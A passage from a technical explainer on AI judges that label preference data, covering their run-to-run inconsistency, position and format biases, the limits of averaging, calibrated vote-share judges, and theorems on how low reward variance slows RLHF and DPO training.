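Researchers know much more about self-inconsistency in AI judges than in people, because a developer can put the same question to an AI judge fifty times in an afternoon, while retesting people is slow and expensive. Lambert's rule of thumb, that AI-generated labels have low noise and high bias, is fairly accurate for recent judges, but less so for small or older ones and for pairs of responses similar in quality.

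### How a judge produces a label

Developers get labels from a judge in three main ways. They can show it both responses and ask which is better. They can ask for a separate score for each response, say from 1 to 10, and prefer the response with the higher score. Or they can read the judge's token probabilities. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write. A developer can use the probabilities of "A" and "B" as a soft label, or average the possible scores:

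$$S=\sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,P(s)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the scores 7, 8 and 9, then $S$ is 7.7.

Sampling is the most obvious source of variance. A model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 it always writes the most probable token. Reading $S$ also avoids the randomness, provided the judge scores without first writing out its reasoning. But the verdict may still depend on the order of the responses, the wording of the instructions, the rating format and the choice of judge.

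### Asking the same question again

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times on identical inputs. On MT-Bench conversations, where the judge picks the better of two models or calls a tie, agreement between a judge's own runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The judges were more consistent when they only had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its article, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 respectively.

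Scores for single responses also vary. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at temperature 0.7. The most stable judges gave their usual score 70 to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40 to 50%. A one-point change in score need not alter which response wins, but it often would, because the scores were closely bunched. Llama 3 70B gave both responses in a pair the same score about 42% of the time on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale. Averaging over token probabilities removed the random variation and broke most ties. It also matched or improved the judges' accuracy on most benchmarks, by up to five percentage points on average.

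Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's votes on a pair went against its own majority. This rate was 2.9% for the 14 most stable pairs and 23.6% for the other 15. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests. The order of the responses was random, so these figures also include order effects.

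Newer judges repeat their verdicts more reliably. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that judges released in 2026 repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judges at temperature 0 and found that agreement between runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench. Part of the improvement over earlier results comes from easier tests or the lower temperature rather than better models.

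### Order, wording and format

Swapping the order of the two responses is a harder test than repeating the question. Norman and colleagues found that the swap changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set on which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) forced four judges to choose between summaries, swapping the order changed from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any 2026 language-model judge it tested, though it describes its tests as fairly simple.

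Position bias depends on the task as well as the judge, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench, where its rate of choosing the first answer was within about four percentage points of 50%. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected this judge's verdict, and it chose the second summary in 794 of them. Developers therefore need to measure position bias on their own prompts.

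Showing responses in a fixed order can hide a judge's position bias. A judge that always chooses the first response has a label variance of 0 when the order is fixed, but 0.25 when it is random. The closest example in Norman and colleagues' tests is Qwen 3 8B, which had both the highest agreement between runs (0.992) and the strongest position bias.

Asking a judge in both orders and averaging the results cancels the advantage of either position, but it can distort a soft label. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 2, as in the sky example, so that an unbiased judge would prefer the better one 88% of the time. If position bias adds 3 to the gap in one order and subtracts 3 in the other, the two probabilities are σ(5) = 0.993 and σ(−1) = 0.269. Their average is 0.63, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.54. The average still favours the better response, but it greatly understates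 the gap. *OSCAR* (2026) found the same effect in real judgements. After averaging over both orders, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to differences in quality was 54% of the value from a model that accounted for position.

The wording of the instructions can also affect a judge's verdict. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent sets of instructions and tried both on ten pairs with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases, which is a high rate, but the sample is very small.

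The rating format can also change a judge's answer. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which Gemma-3-12B rated two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find the cause, they fed five models pairs of inputs that deserved opposite ratings and traced which internal connections carried the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating signal. The models used shared components in the middle and later layers for both rating and yes/no questions, then separate ones to produce the answer. This suggests that some format effects arise after the model has evaluated the text, and that developers could read the evaluation from inside the model, though not with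 closed models, whose internals they cannot see.

### Whether one set of values fits a judge's answers

The Bradley-Terry model assigns one reward to each response, so a judge's answers to different questions should fit the same rewards. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption with prices. The researchers gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked the most that the person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If a model values two rooms at $300 and $350, and both cost the same, its answer to the second question should be $50.

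Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. For each group of questions, the researchers found the dollar values that fitted a model's average answers best, then tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. Their equation for a single answer separates two kinds of error:

$$Y = m + \delta + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the answer implied by the best-fitting values, $\delta$ is a persistent discrepancy for that question, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages to zero. Repeating the question shrinks the average of $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

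No model's answers fitted a single set of values across all the groups. The remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and flats, and 18.9 to 44.9% for hotels. Direct comparisons differed significantly from the difference between separate valuations in 42 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13%. The models' preferred option was much more stable than the stated strength of the preference, so using a judge's scores as reward gaps calls for caution. However, Ford and colleagues did not test judgements of text, and people's stated prices also depend on how they are asked.

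### What averaging can remove

The simplest way to reduce noise is to ask several times. If a judge prefers response A with probability $p$ and its votes are independent, the share of $k$ votes for A has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$. But suppose 60% of people prefer A, a concise answer, and the judge has a bias towards long answers that lowers its own probability of choosing A to 40%. The average squared error of its vote share, as an estimate of the human share, is then

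$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{k}+(0.4-0.6)^2$$

| Votes, $k$ | Variance | Squared bias | Total error | Chance that the majority picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.280 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 27% |
| 101 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 2% |

Averaging the judge's repeated answers makes the soft label more accurate, up to a limit set by the judge's bias, but it makes the majority label worse, because that label becomes almost certain to be the answer most people would reject.

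Taking a majority vote over a few runs improves accuracy slightly. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs raised accuracy on summaries from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. They also argue that switching sampling off harms accuracy, but their figures without sampling (58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%) are all within about one standard deviation of a single sampled run, so deterministic verdicts seem to be about as accurate as one sampled verdict. In Yagubyan's test, 3 votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 90% of the time on average, and 11 votes matched it 95% of the time. The unstable pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reliably bring them to 95%.

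A panel of different judges should help more, since one judge's bias may offset another's. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 on a labelling task with 1,000 items, so its nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Dropping the training samples on which judges disagree would leave errors like these in the data.

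### Judges that label training data

Nearly all of these tests study judges as tools for evaluating models and don't examine the use of their labels in training. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, measured how well judges agreed on an actual training set. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and made a preference pair from the best and the worst. They compared judges using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of responses that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.48 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.51 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A tau of 0.5 means that two judges agree on three quarters of the pairs, or an average of 4.5 of the 6 pairs in a ranking of four.

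The judges almost always agreed on the clearest cases. The researchers had trained the model that wrote the responses to use the word "AI" in its good answers and leave it out of its bad ones. When GPT-4.1 ranked a response containing the word first and one without it last, the other two judges agreed with that order more than 99% of the time. Using only the top and bottom of a ranking therefore avoids many of the contested comparisons in the middle. Responses from an ordinary model would probably differ less in quality, so the judges would agree less often.

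### Repeatable judges and human preferences

High repeatability is weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. The clearest example is a small experiment in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. They gave identical scores on all three runs for 92.3% and 97.3% of answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.340 and 0.275 with the average human score, so the more repeatable judge agreed less with people. Human disagreement can't explain these low correlations, because the nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. However, that is extraordinarily high for ratings of text, and neither judge is close to the current state of the art.

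Norman and colleagues found a similar gap in stronger judges, whose kappa with human labels on MT-Bench ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 across 21 models, compared with raw agreement of 79 to 85%. They attribute the difference to the correction for chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77 if the three verdicts were equally common. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them.

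The best judges may also be about as accurate as human disagreement allows on MT-Bench, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of only 0.478 between people on part of it. On JudgeBench, where answers are right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Low validity is therefore a serious problem for weaker judges, but the MT-Bench figures leave it unclear whether the strongest judges have the same problem.

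Comparing a judge with a single pooled human label can also make the judge look better than it is. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), such comparisons often make judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. A better target for contested pairs is the share of people who prefer each response.

### Training a judge to report vote shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that a random member of a population would prefer response B. This is possible even with one label per pair, because of a class of reward formulas called proper scoring rules. A judge maximises its expected reward under such a rule by reporting the true probability. One of the rules they used is the Brier reward, $1-(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose B and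 0 otherwise. If the true share is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term is the label variance, which the judge can't change, so the judge minimises its expected penalty by setting $q=p$. If 80% of people prefer B, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.20 for reporting 1, and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

The researchers compared two ways to spend about 50,000 labels. In one, they collected 10 labels for each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to write the vote share. In the other, they collected one label for each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. They also tried temperature scaling, a low-compute correction that leaves the judge unchanged and rescales its token probabilities to fit some held-out labels.

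| Method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | Gemma-2-9B: same verdict after swap | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B: same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80% | 0.178 | 65% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80% | 0.117 | 65% |
| 5,000 pairs, 10 labels each | 0.097 | 84% | 0.114 | 83% |
| 50,000 pairs, 1 label each (Brier) | 0.076 | 89% | 0.089 | 90% |

Reinforcement learning on single labels gave the best estimates of the vote share and the least position bias. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied prompts help more than cleaner labels. This is plausible, but the training method changed along with the data, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. Temperature scaling also competes well. On Gemma it achieved most of the reduction in squared error and had a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained judge (0.083 against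 0.088).

The biggest weakness is that the "population" was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a randomly chosen persona each time it supplied a label. The judges therefore learned to predict variation among one model's personas. In a separate test on 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This improvement is in predicting which response most annotators prefer, and doesn't show that the judge can predict how the votes split.

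Human labels are still needed to find out how a judge's bias differs from people's. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight untrained judges matched only 48 to 50% of human labels (with ties as a third option). A single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences did significantly better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that fitting a correction to a whole panel's votes usually gave better probabilities than dropping its weaker members, because even a weak judge's errors can be predictable. More votes from the same judge cannot correct its bias, so a developer with a limited budget for human labels should use some of those labels to correct the judge.

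## Theory of how reward spread limits training updates

Averaging an AI judge's verdicts over both orders of the two responses can shrink a reward gap of 2 to 0.54 without changing which response wins. A reward model trained on such labels would still rank the responses correctly, but their rewards would be closer together. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes RLHF training slow, however accurate the ranking is. Guo and colleagues give a similar theorem for DPO, with PVar in place of reward variance. The RLHF result holds up well. The DPO proof assumes that labels carry no information about quality, so it doesn't cover real preference data, though part of it can be fixed.

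### Why low reward variance slows RLHF

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The easiest case to analyse is a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each complete response. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

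$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward under the policy. Training raises the logits of responses that score above average and lowers the others. If every response has the same reward, nothing moves.

Razin and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so suppose that responses A, B and C to the sky prompt now have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.33, and the gradient is 0.222 for A and −0.111 for each of the others. With rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0, the average and the gradients would all be a tenth as large.

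Real language models write token by token, and all their responses depend on the same parameters. Theorem 1 covers this case. Its proof first bounds the gradient for one prompt. Let $V$ be the reward variance, $L$ the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $J$ the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits. The proof picks a threshold $c$ and splits the responses into two groups:

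- Some responses have rewards within $c$ of the average. If their rewards were exactly average, their contributions would cancel, because raising one probability means lowering others. What remains is at most $2LJc$.
- The other responses have rewards further than $c$ from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the policy writes one of these with a probability of at most $V/c^2$, so together they contribute at most $4LJV/c^2$.

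Choosing $c=V^{1/3}$ makes the total $6LJV^{1/3}$. The gradient therefore vanishes as the variance does.

A small initial gradient makes training slow only if the gradient doesn't grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't when the reward variance $V$ is low, because the higher derivatives of the objective also vanish. In particular, $V$ can grow at a rate of at most $24L^2J^2V^{4/3}$. As $V$ falls, this limit falls faster than $V$ itself, so a low variance takes a long time to recover. Meanwhile, the parameters and the expected reward stay close to their starting values. With a KL penalty, the same argument applies to the reward minus the penalty, which equals the reward at the start of training.

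The result is a minimum time $t_\gamma$ for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar V^{1/3}}$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training, and time is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The full theorem has a second term for the KL penalty, but it matters only when $\beta$ is above 10, far above normal values. If $\bar V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

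The theorem holds for any reward function, including the true reward that the reward model is supposed to estimate. It also holds for the negative of the true reward, so low variance limits how fast training can make the policy worse. Because the theorem uses the average variance over all prompts, it doesn't imply slow improvement on one low-variance prompt in a varied dataset. Training on the other prompts may improve the responses to that one too.

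The bound is too loose to predict how long a real training run will take. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens, $J$ equal to 1 and an average variance of 0.1, the minimum time for a gain of 0.3 is about nine billionths of a unit. $J$ can also grow during training, which would weaken the bound further. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what slows training.

### A worked example

For tabular policies the bound is tighter and applies to each prompt separately. With a single training prompt it is

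$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{2\,(1-e^{-\gamma/2})}{\sqrt V}$$

The sky prompt is simple enough to solve exactly. Let $p$ be the probability of response A, and let the reward model give A a score of $s$ and the other two responses 0. Without a KL penalty, $p$ grows at a rate of $\tfrac32\,s\,p^2(1-p)^2$. Suppose that the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and that the aim is to raise the expected true reward from 0.33 to 0.63:

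| Scores for A, B and C | Reward variance | Minimum time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.222 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.0022 | 5.9 | 34 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.000022 | 59 | 342 |

All three reward models rank the responses perfectly, but the third takes a hundred times as long as the first. The minimum time is about a sixth of the actual time in each case.

Multiplying the scores by 100 would completely solve the problem in this example, because the theory assumes exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in the estimate. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results. A single multiplier also can't help when a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

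### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Theorem 2 shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can raise it quickly.

Suppose a policy writes ten responses equally often. The best has a true reward of 1, and the others have true rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08. One reward model multiplies every true reward by 0.01, so its ranking is perfect. Another gives the best response a score of 1 and the other nine scores within 0.001 of zero, in reverse order. It ranks 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 20%. For a tabular policy, raising the expected true reward by 0.3 takes about 1,100 units of time with the accurate model and about 11 with the inaccurate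 one. The inaccurate model works well because it scores the best response far above the rest, and the responses it misranks have nearly equal true rewards.

The full theorem holds for almost any pair of accuracies, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy usually protects against reward hacking, which becomes a greater risk the longer training runs. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, where the developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This method involves no training, so the size of the reward gaps doesn't matter.

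Theorem 3 shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue, one using a prism and the other using ocean waves, both have a true reward of 1, and all other responses have 0. One policy gives the prism explanation 30% of the time and the wave explanation once in a million responses. Another policy does the reverse, so both start with the same expected true reward. A reward model that gives 1 only to the prism explanation and 0 to everything else needs at most about 5 units of time to raise the first policy's expected true reward from 0.3 to 0.6. For the second policy, its reward variance is only about one in a million, and the same gain takes at least 279 units. A reward model that gives 1 only to the wave explanation improves the second policy quickly and the first slowly.

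A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy would not detect this effect. Similarly, a maths test that gives credit only for a correct final answer is a good source of reward for a model that sometimes solves the problems, but nearly useless for one that never does.

All three theorems make the strong simplifying assumptions that gradients are exact and training steps are infinitely small, and Theorems 2 and 3 also require tabular policies. Razin and colleagues needed tabular policies to prove that training is fast with some reward models, which is much harder than proving that it is slow with others. Assuming exact gradients probably makes the theorems understate the problem, because sampling noise distorts updates most when the true gradient is small. The researchers' experiments, which used sampled gradients and ordinary language models, broadly matched the theory.

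### The bound for DPO

Guo and colleagues wanted an equivalent result for DPO, so that developers could identify prompts that aren't worth labelling. In the notation above, their Theorem 4.1 is

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\big\|\;\le\;8\beta LJ\cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

The left-hand side is the length of the gradient for one prompt. $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is the online PVar, which comes from the policy's own implicit rewards at that point in training.

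The proof resembles the one for RLHF. Let $p$ be the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the winner of a pair beats the loser, and let $\Delta$ be the gradient of the winner's log probability minus that of the loser's. The gradient for the pair is $-\beta(1-p)\Delta$, and the length of $\Delta$ is at most $4LJ$. If $p$ were one half for every pair, all pairs would have the same weight. In the proof, winners and losers come from the same distribution, so their contributions would cancel on average. This leaves only the part of the gradient due to $p$ differing from one half, so pairs with $p$ within $c$ of one half add at most $4\beta LJc$ to the length of the average gradient.

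Chebyshev's inequality limits the other pairs' share of the total to $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4\beta LJ\cdot\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. The sum of the two groups' bounds is smallest when $c=(2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives $7.56\,\beta LJ\cdot\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$. Guo and colleagues round the constant up to 8.

A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Because of the cancellation, only the distance of $p$ from one half matters, and the average distance is at most the square root of PVar. The gradient is therefore at most $4\beta LJ\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$. For a PVar of 0.064, this is $1.0\,\beta LJ$, compared with $3.2\,\beta LJ$ from the published theorem. The distance of $p$ from one half is never more than one half, so the gradient can't exceed $2\beta LJ$ whatever the PVar. The published bound is therefore informative only when PVar is below 1/64, or about 0.016.

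### What the proof assumes about labels

The theorem has a more serious problem at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. The online PVar is then zero for every prompt, so the upper bound on the gradient is also zero. If this bound applied to ordinary DPO, training could never begin.

In practice, training does begin, because every labelled pair starts with a weight of one half. The gradient for a pair is then $-\tfrac12\beta\Delta$, which is zero only if the winner and the loser affect the parameters in the same way. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO with labels from an outside judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that one training step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to the difference between its actual win rate and the win rate implied by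 the policy's implicit rewards. For the sky prompt, response A wins 88% of its comparisons with B and C. The policy initially implies 50%, so A's implicit reward rises.

(This formula leaves out the effect of training on one response on the probability of another. Kim and colleagues found that this effect can be large when responses have similar meanings, and that after a step on a whole dataset, many winning responses became less likely.)

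The discrepancy comes from an assumption in Guo and colleagues' Appendix B that the winner and loser are drawn independently from the policy. Nothing makes the winner the better response, so the labels are effectively coin flips. With such labels, the theorem is correct and the gradient should be zero at the start of training. Later in training, the labels would only pull the policy back towards the reference policy. The online PVar limits the strength of that pull, which isn't what a developer wants to know.

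### A version that works with real labels

The argument can be repaired by including the labeller. Draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the policy, and let $q$ be the chance that the labeller prefers $y_1$. Now let $p$ be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to $y_1$, and $\Delta$ the gradient of its log probability minus that of $y_2$. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

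$$-\beta\big[q(1-p)-(1-q)p\big]\Delta \;=\; -\beta\,(q-p)\,\Delta$$

Guo and colleagues' proof is the special case in which $q$ is always one half. With real labels, $p$ is one half at the start of training, and the gradient for the prompt is at most

$$4\beta LJ\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(q-\tfrac12)^2\big]}$$

The quantity under the square root is also a PVar, but it uses the labeller's preferences instead of the policy's. This supports the method that Guo and colleagues use in practice, which estimates PVar with an external reward model. If the reward model's probabilities match the labeller's, a low estimate implies a small average gradient at the start of training.

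At the start of training, a single label pushes the policy with a strength of $\beta/2$ in one direction or the other, whatever the PVar. Over many labels, the push has an average of $\beta(q-\tfrac12)$ and a variance of $\beta^2q(1-q)$. For A and B, the average is $0.38\beta$ and the standard deviation is $0.32\beta$. For B and C, the average is zero and the standard deviation is $0.5\beta$. Label variance therefore determines the noise in the first training step, while a pair's contribution to PVar determines the square of the average push.

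A low-PVar prompt doesn't necessarily produce small updates. If its responses are different texts of equal quality, each label can move the parameters a long way, but another label might move them back. If the responses are nearly identical, as they might be for "Are you an AI assistant?", $\Delta$ is probably small as well. PVar doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends only on preferences, not on the texts.

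The repaired bound also doesn't cover the common practice of labelling whichever response has the higher reward-model score as the winner. In that case $q$ is 1 or 0 even when the scores are almost equal, and the labeller's PVar is close to its maximum of 0.25 for every prompt without exact ties. The labels no longer cancel, so a tiny difference in score produces as large a gradient as a big difference does. Guo and colleagues made most of their training pairs this way, using the responses with the highest and lowest scores. If selecting prompts with high PVar improved their models, smaller gradients on the other prompts are unlikely to be the main reason. A better explanation might be that labels are more often right, and more worth learning, when the scores are far apart.

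### Estimating PVar before training

Theorem 4.2 tries to connect the online PVar to an estimate that a developer can compute in advance. It replaces $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ in the earlier bound with $\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}+\Xi$, where $\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}$ is the estimate from a fixed reward model and the initial policy, and $\Xi$ is an error term. The error term has three parts:

- twice the largest difference between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score for any response;
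- a multiple of the reward model's largest error compared with the true reward;
- six times the total variation distance between the current and initial distributions of response pairs. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of pairs, so it runs from 0 to 1.

PVar can't exceed 0.25, so the theorem is useless whenever $\Xi$ is larger than that. At the start of training, the implicit rewards are all zero, and the first part of $\Xi$ is twice the largest absolute score. It exceeds 0.25 if any response has a score above 0.125 or below −0.125. With the original scores of 2, 0 and 0 for the sky prompt, $\Xi$ is at least 4.

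Shifting the scores reduces the error without changing any reward gap, but not by enough. Centred scores of 1, −1 and −1 still give an error of at least 2. More generally, even with the best possible shift, $\Xi$ at the start is at least eight times the PVar estimate it is added to.

Training doesn't solve the problem, because the first part of the error shrinks only if the implicit rewards move towards the reward model's scores. That requires the policy to change, which increases the third part. In the sky example with $\beta$ equal to 1, the solution raises the probability of A from 33% to 79%. The distance between the old and new distributions of pairs is then at least 0.45, so the third part alone is at least 2.7.

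Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the error terms don't dominate. They argue that DPO's implicit KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, and that their experimental results suggest the errors are small enough. But unless $\beta$ is large, a policy that stays close to the reference policy has implicit rewards close to zero, which keeps the first part of the error high. Good experimental results could show that PVar is a useful way to choose prompts, but the inequality would still be uninformative, because $\Xi$ is too large even when the reward model is perfect.

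### Why high spread need not help

A low upper bound on the gradient forces the gradient to be small, but a high one allows it to have any size from zero up to the bound. So Guo and colleagues aren't justified in saying that selecting prompts by estimated PVar is effective because PVar "directly contributes to a higher upper bound" on the gradient.

Variance above zero does not guarantee a large gradient. When DPO training has reached the solution for the sky prompt, the average gradient is zero because the policy's implied preferences match the labeller's, yet the online PVar is still about 0.05. In RLHF, suppose that a tabular policy writes 10,000 responses equally often, and that half have a reward of 1 and half have −1. The reward variance is 1, the highest possible for rewards in this range, but the gradient has a length of only 0.01, because each response has such a low probability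 that its own logit barely moves. A real language model might do better, since good responses often share features that training can reinforce together.

A large gradient can also point in the wrong direction. If response C were mistakenly scored −4, the PVar of the sky prompt would rise, and the policy would learn to avoid a response that people like as much as B. Razin and colleagues saw something similar in one set of experiments, where training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most but not the true reward.

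A theorem can guarantee fast improvement only if it specifies which responses get high scores. Razin and colleagues prove such a theorem for tabular policies, as a step towards Theorems 2 and 3. It requires the reward model to give a group of good responses similar scores, well above the policy's average. The policy must already produce these responses reasonably often, the KL penalty must be weak, and bad responses with above-average scores must be very rare.

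The last condition is extremely strict. Suppose that one good response starts with a probability of 10% and needs to reach 50%, and that its score is 1 above the average. The guarantee then requires the combined initial probability of all highly scored bad responses to be at most about $2\times10^{-282}$. Training may well succeed under much looser conditions, but the theorem cannot guarantee that a real reward model with high variance will train a language model effectively.

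## Theory of training on people who disagree

The theorems about reward variance and PVar assume that each response has one true reward. If people want different things, each person has their own rewards, and training combines them by a rule that the developer may never have considered. Even with unlimited data, the resulting policy can differ from the one best for people on average.

### Why one Bradley-Terry model cannot fit a mixture

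Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses A and B. Everyone in the first group has a reward gap of +4 in favour of A, and everyone in the second has a gap of −1. The mean gap is 1.5. If everyone had that gap, A would get 82% of the votes. The actual share is

$$\frac{\sigma(4)+\sigma(-1)}{2}=\frac{0.982+0.269}{2}=0.625$$

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to this share gives a reward gap of log(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, a third of the mean gap. The first group already votes for A 98% of the time, so the strength of its preference adds few extra votes. Averaging a position-biased judge's verdicts shrinks the reward gap in the same way.

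With two responses, the model can predict the vote share correctly even though it gets the gap wrong. With three, it may get the vote shares wrong as well. For example, if we add a response C and each group's gap between B and C is the same as its gap between A and B, the gaps between A and C are +8 and −2. Gaps in a Bradley-Terry model must add up, so a model that fits the vote shares for A against B and B against C has a gap of 1.03 between A and C. It predicts that A gets 74% of the votes against C, but the actual share is 56%. No single set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so training produces a compromise.

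### The case for average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide the population into types with different reward functions and argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward across people. They start from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards shouldn't change which response is best for the group.

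Maximising the lowest reward fails this test. Suppose one person's rewards for two responses are 3 and 1, and another's are 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the second wins. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards changes the lowest rewards to 3 and 1, so the first response wins. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass the test. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

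The argument assumes that a response's combined score depends only on people's rewards for that response. Without this assumption, other rules pass the test too, including the one DPO follows.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care. A person who chooses A over B 98% of the time has a gap of about 4, and one who chooses A 73% of the time has a gap of about 1, but the second person may care more and annotate less carefully. Average reward therefore measures average benefit only if people who care more also choose more consistently.

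### DPO ranks responses by Borda count

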